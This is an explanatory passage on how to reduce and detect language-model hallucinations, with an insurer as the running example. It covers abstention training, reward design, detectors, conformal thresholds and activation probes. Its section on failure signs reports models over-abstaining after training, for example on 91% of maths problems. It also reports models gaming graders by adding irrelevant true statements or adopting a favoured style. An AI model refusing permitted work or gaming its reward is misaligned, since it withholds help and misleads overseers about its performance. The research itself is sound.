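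The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With longer training it learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy on these questions fell roughly in proportion to how many of them it had learned. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on test facts that the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 96% at the peak to 56% after 50 passes.

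Developers can avoid most of this damage by stopping training when accuracy peaks or by removing facts the model doesn't know from the training set. Keeping only the easy facts is a less obvious mistake. Training only on facts that the model always got right gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts that it got right some of the time.

PaLM 2-S is an old model. The test did not let it abstain, so "hallucination" here means any wrong answer. Later work suggests how the damage might arise. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), researchers have found that a fine-tuned model facing a question it can't answer imitates the answers it learned for unfamiliar training examples. Others have found that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

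For the insurer, this is a good reason to leave the policy details in the documents and use training only to change how the model behaves. Half of the training examples could include the passage that contains the answer, and the rest could omit it and have the model say it does not know.

### How VeriFY works

VeriFY is a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to question its own answers. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, build each training example in five stages, illustrated here with an invented case:

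1. The model answers a question. Asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, it says Charlotte Brontë.
2. A stronger model writes a probing question based on that answer, such as "Which novels did Charlotte Brontë publish?"
3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer. It lists *Jane Eyre*, *Shirley* and *Villette*.
4. With the probing question and reply in view, it answers the original question again, this time with George Eliot.
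5. The stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer. If they aren't, it ends with an abstention.

This example ends with an abstention even though the second answer is right, because the method treats disagreement as a sign that the model lacks reliable knowledge. After fine-tuning, the model writes all the stages itself before its short final reply. It no longer needs the stronger model, but it writes more text for each question.

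The researchers used questions from TriviaQA and kept only examples with a right first answer and a verdict of "consistent", or a wrong first answer and a verdict of "inconsistent". They discarded cases in which the model repeated the same mistake, so VeriFY can probably do little about falsehoods that a model states consistently.

The examples also contain false statements. Training the model to imitate the whole example would make "Charlotte Brontë" a more probable answer to the question about *Middlemarch*. VeriFY avoids this by leaving hallucinated stages out of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The model still reads the wrong answer as context for the later stages, but training doesn't raise that answer's probability. Minimal masking leaves out only the wrong stages, while span masking leaves out everything up to and including the last wrong stage. If the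 second answer had also been wrong, span masking would have left out the probing question too.

Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY lowered hallucination rates by 9.7–53.3% and recall by 0.4–5.7%. Recall is the share of questions the original model answered correctly that the trained model still answers. The paper's detailed results for TriviaQA don't match these ranges, and both the reduction in wrong answers and the loss of recall are larger. Across eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, VeriFY with span masking cut wrong answers by 34–76%, and the trained models withheld answers to 6–15% of the questions the original models had answered correctly.

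The paper compares VeriFY with two simpler methods. Knowledge probing fine-tunes the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency involves no training: the system asks the same question several times and abstains if the answers disagree. For Gemma-2-9B, the results per hundred questions give these scores, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer:

| | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
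|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 55 | 11 | −121 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 57 | 44 | 2 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 63 | 40 | −28 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 64 | 51 | 11 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 65 | 45 | −15 |

VeriFY does well here, but the case for masking is weaker than the paper suggests. Altinisik and colleagues prefer the masked versions because they score higher on a measure that combines recall with the share of attempted answers that are correct. With a penalty of 3 or 9, the unmasked version is better for this model. The same tradeoff appears in five of the eight models, where span masking produced more correct answers but also more wrong ones. In the other three, it produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

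A developer also has to build new examples for each family of models. Gemma-2-9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions when trained on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 15% when trained on examples it had generated itself.

### What to reward

With reinforcement learning, the developer's main decision is what earns a reward. Suppose that the model's best answer to a customer's question has a 40% chance of being right, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Four possible rewards then have these expected values:

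| Reward | Best answer | "I don't know" | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (1 or 0) | 0.40 | 0 | Answering |
| TruthRL (1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong) | −0.20 | 0 | Abstaining |
| RLCR (1 or 0, minus a penalty for miscalibration) | 0.16 if the model states 40% confidence, −0.09 if it states 90% | 0 | Answering with 40% confidence |
| Retrieval-checked (1 if no false claim, otherwise 0) | 0.40 | 1 | Abstaining |

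#### Credit for abstaining

TruthRL uses the net score as a reward, which favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50% and abstaining when it is below. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gives three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.125, so the abstention is slightly better than average and becomes more probable. If five attempts are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less probable.

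*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before training, the model got 49% of the test questions right and 44% wrong. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the share of correct answers to 60% but almost eliminated abstentions, so 40% of answers were still wrong. The paper's own method gave 57% right and 19% wrong.

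Without retrieved documents, TruthRL mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions. Averaged over four sets of questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 53% to 21%, while accuracy stayed near 32%. The method also seems to help stronger models less. The average net score rose from −16 to 26 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama with retrieval, but only from 22 to 30 for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the paper. Companies' newest models may therefore have gained less from similar training than the small models did.

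Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions a reward of −0.5 or 0.5. These values correspond to penalties of 1/3 and 3 for a wrong answer, or confidence thresholds of 25% and 75%. The CRAG results per hundred questions were:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 31 | −23 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 37 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 35 | 3 |

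The paper concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but it scores all three models with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which is the penalty that this reward corresponds to. With a penalty of 3, only the model that received 0.5 for abstaining scores higher than never answering. The insurer should therefore base the training reward on the cost of its own errors rather than copy the published one.

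#### A term for calibration

RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The reward therefore favours stating confidence accurately and, since p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right.

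Some measures of calibration lack this second property. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a logarithmic penalty can reward deliberate mistakes. With that penalty, the answer with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.27, even when the model states its confidence honestly, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets 0. RLCR uses the Brier penalty, which can't exceed 1, so the honest attempt has the higher expected reward, 0.16 compared with 0 for the deliberate mistake.

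Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This calibration error was 0.37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). Telling the first model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

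A model trained with RLCR always answers rather than abstaining, so the system around it has to withhold answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. This suits the insurer, which can set different thresholds for questions about flood cover and office hours without retraining the model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the same reward to the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

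#### Claims checked against retrieved text

TruthRL and RLCR need questions with a known answer. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) designed a reward that also works for long answers. Before training, they collected up to ten relevant web pages for each question. During training, a search program picks the passages most relevant to each attempt, and a checking model looks for contradictions between those passages and the attempt. The attempt earns 1 if the checker finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

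An honest "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns a reward of 1. If this were the only reward, a model would do best to abstain whenever it had any doubt, even if its answer was 90% likely to be right. The penalty for drifting from the original model keeps it answering. Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models in the experiment, rarely abstained at first, so it could gain reward with the least drift by changing only the answers most likely to be wrong.

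Training lowered Qwen3-8B's share of false claims in long answers from 62% to 38%, and its average error rate on two sets of short questions from 61% to 28%. Scoring each answer by its percentage of supported claims worked about as well for long answers (41% false claims) but less well for short ones (42% errors). Supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight sampled answers barely helped, leaving 61% of claims in long answers false. Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors remaining in the chosen answers.

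On PopQA, the model went from about 20 right and 71 wrong answers per hundred questions to 18 right and 27 wrong. That is a large improvement, but the net score is still −9, and a model that always abstains would score 0. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, the net score rose from about −1 to 16. The paper's summary reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers on the two tests, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

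The checker looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail passes if the retrieved pages don't mention the subject. An insurer training a model on its own policies would want the checker to reject unsupported claims too, at least those about cover, amounts and deadlines.

### How reasoning training can reduce refusals

Developers now routinely use right-or-wrong rewards to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, but this can make a model much less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems, all of which had answers, and never rewarded a refusal. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 2% to 9% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, although the prompt told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. The researchers report that such training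 could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded the model for refusing those. The same model now refused 85% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions. Although the new training problems were all mathematical, the test questions included a set about facts nobody knows, such as where all aliens are located.

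The training also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,320 school-level problems, from 90% to 85%, a drop too large to be due to chance. Errors in the training data may have caused some of it. Another model, o3-mini, had written the unanswerable versions of the problems, and two of the researchers judged only 87% of a sample to be correct. Some of the incorrect ones may have taught the model to refuse problems it could solve. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse mathematical problems.

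This remedy addresses only part of the problem. When a problem has an answer, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn 0, so training still favors guessing. The model learns to detect when a question lacks necessary information, which is different from abstaining when an answer exists but the model can't reliably give it. The insurer needs both, because customers leave out details and also ask about clauses that the model hasn't seen.

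Rewarding general quality can also make a model less accurate. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using a model that rated answers from 0 to 10, and the share of false claims in long answers rose from 62% to 65%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1, because the rater gave more weight to detail.

### Training the answering model or a separate selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, published in October 2026, compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B.

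The baseline was a calibrated filter. The original model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true. The researchers took the probability the model gave to "True", calibrated it using 500 questions with known answers, and showed the answer only if the calibrated probability exceeded the threshold. For the selector, they added a small set of extra parameters to a copy of the model and fine-tuned it on 8,000 question-answer pairs to predict whether an answer was right.

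They also trained the answering model directly with four variants of reinforcement learning. Rewards and test scores both follow the paper's penalty rule, which subtracts the threshold from the mark for every answer, right or wrong. These are averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%:

| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
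| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter, with fewer errors among the answers. Its advantage appeared in all three training runs. Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did, but every variant scored below the filter on TriviaQA. The planned comparisons between variants were inconclusive, including the comparison of a reward that follows the requested threshold with a fixed reward. With either kind of reward, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the answer rate by only about two percentage points.

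One possible reason is that the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all eight attempts at a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. The differences from the average stay the same, so the model learns nothing from the penalty about when to abstain. At least one attempt in the group has to be an abstention, which is a problem for models that seldom abstain to begin with.

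I don't think this result shows that reinforcement learning is ineffective in general. Each run used only 504 questions, while the selector had 2,000. The grader also required an exact match with a reference answer. A review of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that the grader had marked wrong, though the 150 were chosen to cover different cases and are not representative. Such errors distort both training and test results. TruthRL, which used a model as its grader, achieved much larger gains.

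Damani and colleagues' results are also more favourable to training the answering model. They compared RLCR with a separate classifier that predicted whether the conventionally trained model's answers were right. After training on HotpotQA, the classifier's calibration error on similar questions was 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03. On six other sets of questions, RLCR gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the classifier. But after training on mathematics, the classifier did so 78% of the time on mathematical problems, compared with 67% for RLCR.

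A selector or filter is the sensible thing for the insurer to try first. It is faster to train: the three selector runs took 1.9 hours, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7. It also works with a fixed threshold, and the insurer can remove it without losing anything if it fails. But the insurer must train the selector on its own customers' questions or other questions it handles, because the selector trained on TriviaQA scored slightly worse than always abstaining on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

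### Signs that training has gone wrong

Training a model to abstain on one subject can make it abstain too often on others. Wei and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning, a method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it can't answer. They labelled a CRAG question as unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91% of the GSM8K math problems and solved 2%, although the original model had solved 83%. Testers should therefore include ordinary tasks that the model could already do, such as adding up the items in a claim.

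A poor grader can cause the same collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's grading model with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. The rule presumably rejected so many correct answers that abstaining was the safest way to earn reward. The model answered under 4% of the questions wrongly, but that figure is as misleading as MiniCPM5-1B's low hallucination rate, because the model rarely answered at all.

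Shorter answers aren't always worse. After the retrieval-checked training, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30 claims to about 14 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). With a weaker penalty for drifting, though, the model wrote very short answers that said little. Rewarding the percentage of supported claims also led to emptier answers, with broad statements that are hard to get wrong, and lowered the win rate from 55% to 42% on AlpacaEval, where a model judges which of two answers is better. To check whether shorter answers have lost useful information, the insurer's testers should count the correct claims per answer and have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which.

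Models can also exploit the grader. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the percentage of claims that the sources didn't contradict, the model added true but less relevant statements. When they used a rating from 0 to 10 instead, it adopted a style that the grader favoured. The usual precaution is to run the final test with a different grader from the one that supplied the reward. TruthRL passed this check when three judging models gave it net scores between 36 and 40 on CRAG, compared with 2 to 7 for the original model. Three models can still share a weakness, so people should check a sample as well.

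Finally, the gain may shrink or disappear on new subjects. On TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B trained with VeriFY and span masking withheld 6% of the answers it knew, and 12% of the answers it gave were wrong. On HotpotQA, these figures were 18% and 46%. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on other sets of questions, though this was still less than half the error of the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR in mathematics improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%. If the insurer trains its model on questions about home insurance, the testers should keep back questions about a different product, such as travel insurance, and check that the model answers and abstains sensibly on them before customers use it.

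## Checking answers by resampling, verification and internal signals

Some answers will be wrong however well the insurer trains its model, but the insurer can try to catch them before customers see them. A detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, and the system withholds answers that score above a threshold. Some detectors need only the model's text, while others need the probability the model gave to each token, which not every model provider supplies, or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. Usually only someone who runs the model can access the activations.

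### What a detector is worth

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% wrong. The detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct answers:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the customer | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Withheld | 90 | 80 | 170 |

The share of wrong answers among those customers see falls from 10% to about 2.4% (20 of 830), but more than half of the withheld answers were correct. If each wrong answer loses L points, the total score changes from 900 − 100L to 810 − 20L, so the filter helps only if L is above 90/80, or about 1.1. For questions about claims deadlines, where the insurer sets L at 9, the score rises from 0 to 630. For questions about office hours, where L is 1, it falls from 800 to 790.

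The same detector is less useful on a better model. If only 1% of answers are wrong, it catches 8 errors but withholds 99 correct answers, so the filter helps only if L is above 12.

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The insurer also needs to know how many errors the detector catches at an acceptable false alarm rate, such as the 10% in this example.

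### Asking the model to doubt itself

The easiest check is to instruct the model to admit uncertainty. This worked well in Hintsanen's small test, but it also made GPT-5 mini withhold many correct answers in the I-CALM experiment. Asking for a confidence level gives the insurer a number to set a threshold on, though models tend to overstate their confidence. Rewording the request may not fix this. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that different ways of asking helped unevenly.

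Asking the model to reconsider its answer is also unreliable. In *From Illusion to Insight*, a survey of ways to reduce hallucination, Kazlaris, Antoniou and colleagues (2025) report that self-reflection helps only models above a certain size, such as 70 billion parameters, and can add errors in smaller ones. The wording of the question also matters. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) found that when ChatGPT was asked yes-or-no questions, it tended to agree with the claim in the question, whether or not it was true.

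Their own method, chain-of-verification, avoids this by asking open questions:

1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, it includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It now says Chicago.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of these answers and leaves Clinton out.

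Hiding the draft in step 3 matters because a model tends to repeat a claim that is already in its prompt. The researchers tested the method on biographies written by Llama 65B and scored them with FActScore, which measures the percentage of claims that are supported. The score rose from 55.9 to 60.8 when the model wrote and answered its questions in one prompt along with the draft, and to 63.7 when it answered each question separately. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4.

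The biographies also became shorter, from 16.6 claims to 12.3 on average. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported claims before, and 8.8 and 3.5 after, so the method removed about half of the unsupported claims but few of the supported ones. Lists of people by profession and birthplace lost a larger share of their correct answers. Wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second drop relatively small, though it is more than a third.

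Chain-of-verification works when a model can correctly answer separate questions about facts it got wrong in its draft. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Asking again doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. The insurer should therefore have its model answer the checking questions from the policy documents.

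Llama 65B is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain. VeriFY, which trains a model to run a similar check on itself, is more recent evidence that the idea can work.

### Asking the same question again

If a model has learned a fact, it should state it consistently when sampled repeatedly, while invented details should vary between answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect hallucinations from text alone. The model generates its main answer at temperature 0, then 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, which makes them vary. For each sentence in the main answer, the method prompts a model to classify whether each of the 20 other answers supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If 3 of the 20 answers support "She was born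 in Leeds in 1931" and the other 17 are classified as "no", the sentence scores 0.85 and is probably invented.

The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about individuals. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. At finding the accurate sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 67, where random guessing scores 27 and a perfect detector scores 100. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 54.

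Checking a passage this way takes a lot of computing, because comparing eight sentences with 20 samples requires 160 judgements. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Another version, which takes much less computing, counts words and flags a sentence if one of its words rarely appears in the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, extends this method by counting words with very similar meanings together.

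### Semantic entropy

Short answers allow a simpler comparison. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "28 days" and "You have four weeks" form one group. If p is the share of the ten answers in a group, the text-only version of semantic entropy is

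semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to report a burst pipe, and the right answer is 28 days. If six answers give 28 days, three give 30 and one gives 60, the entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All give 28 days, in different words | 0 |
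| Six give 28 days, three 30, one 60 | 0.90 |
| Each gives a different deadline | 2.30 |
| All give 30 days | 0 |

Without the grouping, ten different phrasings of "28 days" would count as ten different answers, with an entropy of 2.30. The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly treated the answer as uncertain.

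Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79. The average was 0.69 for both entropy calculated from the wording alone and a classifier trained on the models' activations, and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The semantic entropy score weights the groups by token probabilities, but counting answers, as in the formula above, performed about as well.

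Semantic entropy has done less well in later tests. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) measured an AUC of 0.81 for it on trivia questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.71 on long answers. The ordinary entropy of the model's token probabilities did about as well or better in both cases. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, and report an average AUC of about 0.53 over ten models, little better than chance. One likely reason is that a model can decline such a question ten times in the same way, which gives the same entropy as confidently giving the same answer ten times.

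The cost depends on the product. Processing the insurer's retrieved passages ten times for each question would cost about £360 a month instead of £36, not including the cost of generating and grouping the answers.

### Why a repeated falsehood escapes

The last row of the table above is a wrong answer with an entropy of zero. The formula uses only each group's share, so replacing "28 days" with "30 days" in every answer leaves the result unchanged. SelfCheckGPT would also give the false deadline a score near 0, because every sample supports it. More samples don't help if the model always gives the same answer. If the model states a falsehood 95% of the time, it will appear in all ten samples in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

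Errors that a model repeats across samples can come from common misconceptions in the training text, or from misapplying a familiar general rule such as a 30-day deadline. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The three different titles for Kalai's dissertation are an example. A second model may also miss a repeated falsehood, since it has probably learned from much of the same text.

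An independent source can catch errors that comparing samples misses. Manakul and colleagues checked GPT-3's sentences about people against the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article instead of against other samples. The score for finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't wholly invented rose from 53 to 65. The insurer's independent source is the policy itself, so comparing each answer with the cited passage should come before any test of agreement between samples.

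### Using token probabilities

Detecting hallucinations from token probabilities requires no extra samples. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability, but after "John Smith is a", it spreads probability over many professions. A detector can score a sentence by its least likely token or by the entropy over all possible tokens at each position. The main weakness is that a low probability can reflect unusual phrasing rather than an uncertain fact.

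If a company doesn't supply the probabilities, the insurer could estimate them by running the text through an open model. Manakul and colleagues tried this on GPT-3's passages and it worked poorly, with some of the substitute models performing close to chance. This is probably because models differ in style, so words that were natural for GPT-3 were given low probabilities by other models.

The calibrated filter in the previous section used another token probability, the one the model assigned to "True" when judging its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method seemed to improve with model size, so their comparison, which used 2023 models, may understate how well it works now.

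### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

Any of these scores needs a threshold, and a method called conformal abstention chooses one with a statistical guarantee. The testers take n held-out questions with known answers, collect the model's answers and their confidence scores, and choose a maximum error share α. Under the standard rule, they then pick the least cautious threshold that satisfies

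(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong answers that the system would still give. With 500 questions and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 24, because 25/501 is just under 5% and 26/501 is above it. The testers raise the confidence threshold until no more than 24 wrong answers get through.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied this approach to a score based on how similar a model judged its own sampled answers to be. The method kept errors within the chosen limit on several closed-book question sets. It abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on one set with long answers, and performed about as well as those methods on TriviaQA. The procedure needs a second threshold for deciding whether two answers match. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes how to set both thresholds with one set of questions.

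The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% limit, although half of its answers are false. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out questions, so one set of 500 could easily leave the true error share at 6%. It also averages over topics, so questions about flood cover could have an error share of 20% if those about office hours had almost none.

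It fails if new questions differ from the held-out ones, because the mathematics assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that a new question could just as well have been one of the 500. This no longer holds if the insurer launches a travel policy, a storm brings a rush of unusual claims, or the supplier updates the model. The testers would then need new held-out questions. The grades must also be right, since the procedure can control only the errors that the grader recognises.

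A weak score makes the system abstain more, but the guarantee still holds. Suppose that for 6% of questions, the model repeats the same false answer with full confidence. No threshold can separate these answers from correct ones with full confidence, so the system can meet a 5% limit only by declining every question.

### How a probe learns to find errors

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

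p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a word as the model writes it. Preparing the training data takes the most work, because someone has to mark which words are false.

Obeso and colleagues wrote more than 20,000 prompts that call for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each of these details in the models' answers and labelled it as supported or not, counting it as hallucinated if there wasn't enough information. Training rewarded the probe for flagging at least one token in each false detail, because the error may be in only part of it, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002".

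The researchers compared two kinds of probe with other detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. One was linear, and the other also added a small set of trainable parameters to the model itself. The tests were long general answers (LongFact), long medical answers (HealthBench), trivia and mathematics:

| AUC | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH | LongFact errors caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
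| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Probe with added parameters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 72% |

These results reverse those of Farquhar and colleagues, whose trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy, especially on question sets outside its training data. The newer probes were trained on long answers with a label for each detail, which may explain much of the difference. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long ones. The newer probes also did well on medical and mathematical questions, even though the training data included neither, which suggests that they depend less on the subject.

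The labels limit what we can conclude from the figures. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The researchers used the same procedure to label the long answers in the tests, so a high AUC there partly measures how well the probe matches Claude's labels.

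A 10% false alarm rate is also a bigger problem for long answers, because it applies to each detail. If false alarms were independent, an answer with 20 correct details would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that withheld every flagged answer would withhold most answers this long, so it would do better to mark the suspicious detail or look it up.

Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers to the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model whenever the probe's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for real use.

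The insurer could use a probe even if it rents a model whose activations it can't see. It could run the finished text through an open model and use a probe on that model to score the text. When the researchers tried this with five open models, the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored its own model's text. But probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, perhaps because a small model lacks some of the facts that a larger one gets right.

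A greater problem for the insurer is that these probes were trained to detect invented details, not contradictions with a supplied document. The "30 days" deadline is real but comes from another policy, so the probes may miss the error. The insurer would need labelled examples of its own model departing from the policies.

### Probes as training rewards

A probe can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, using Gemma-3-12B and about 20,000 prompts from Obeso and colleagues' collection. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it.

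Two more probes score the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for readability and for staying on topic, so a correction that is true but irrelevant gets a low reward. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web while producing most of them. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

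The paper reports 58% fewer hallucinations than with the original model, but most of this depends on running the probes while the model writes. It breaks down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Earlier corrections, left in the text, make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

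The full result also requires generating 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose the best. The trained model alone gives a 10% reduction. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and its corrections left in the text, gave a reduction of about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement came without reinforcement learning.

The monitor caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model still made. The model corrected 22% of the caught claims, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly, so about two-thirds of all the false claims remained unresolved. About 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false.

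Prasad and colleagues found few side effects. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the text break down.

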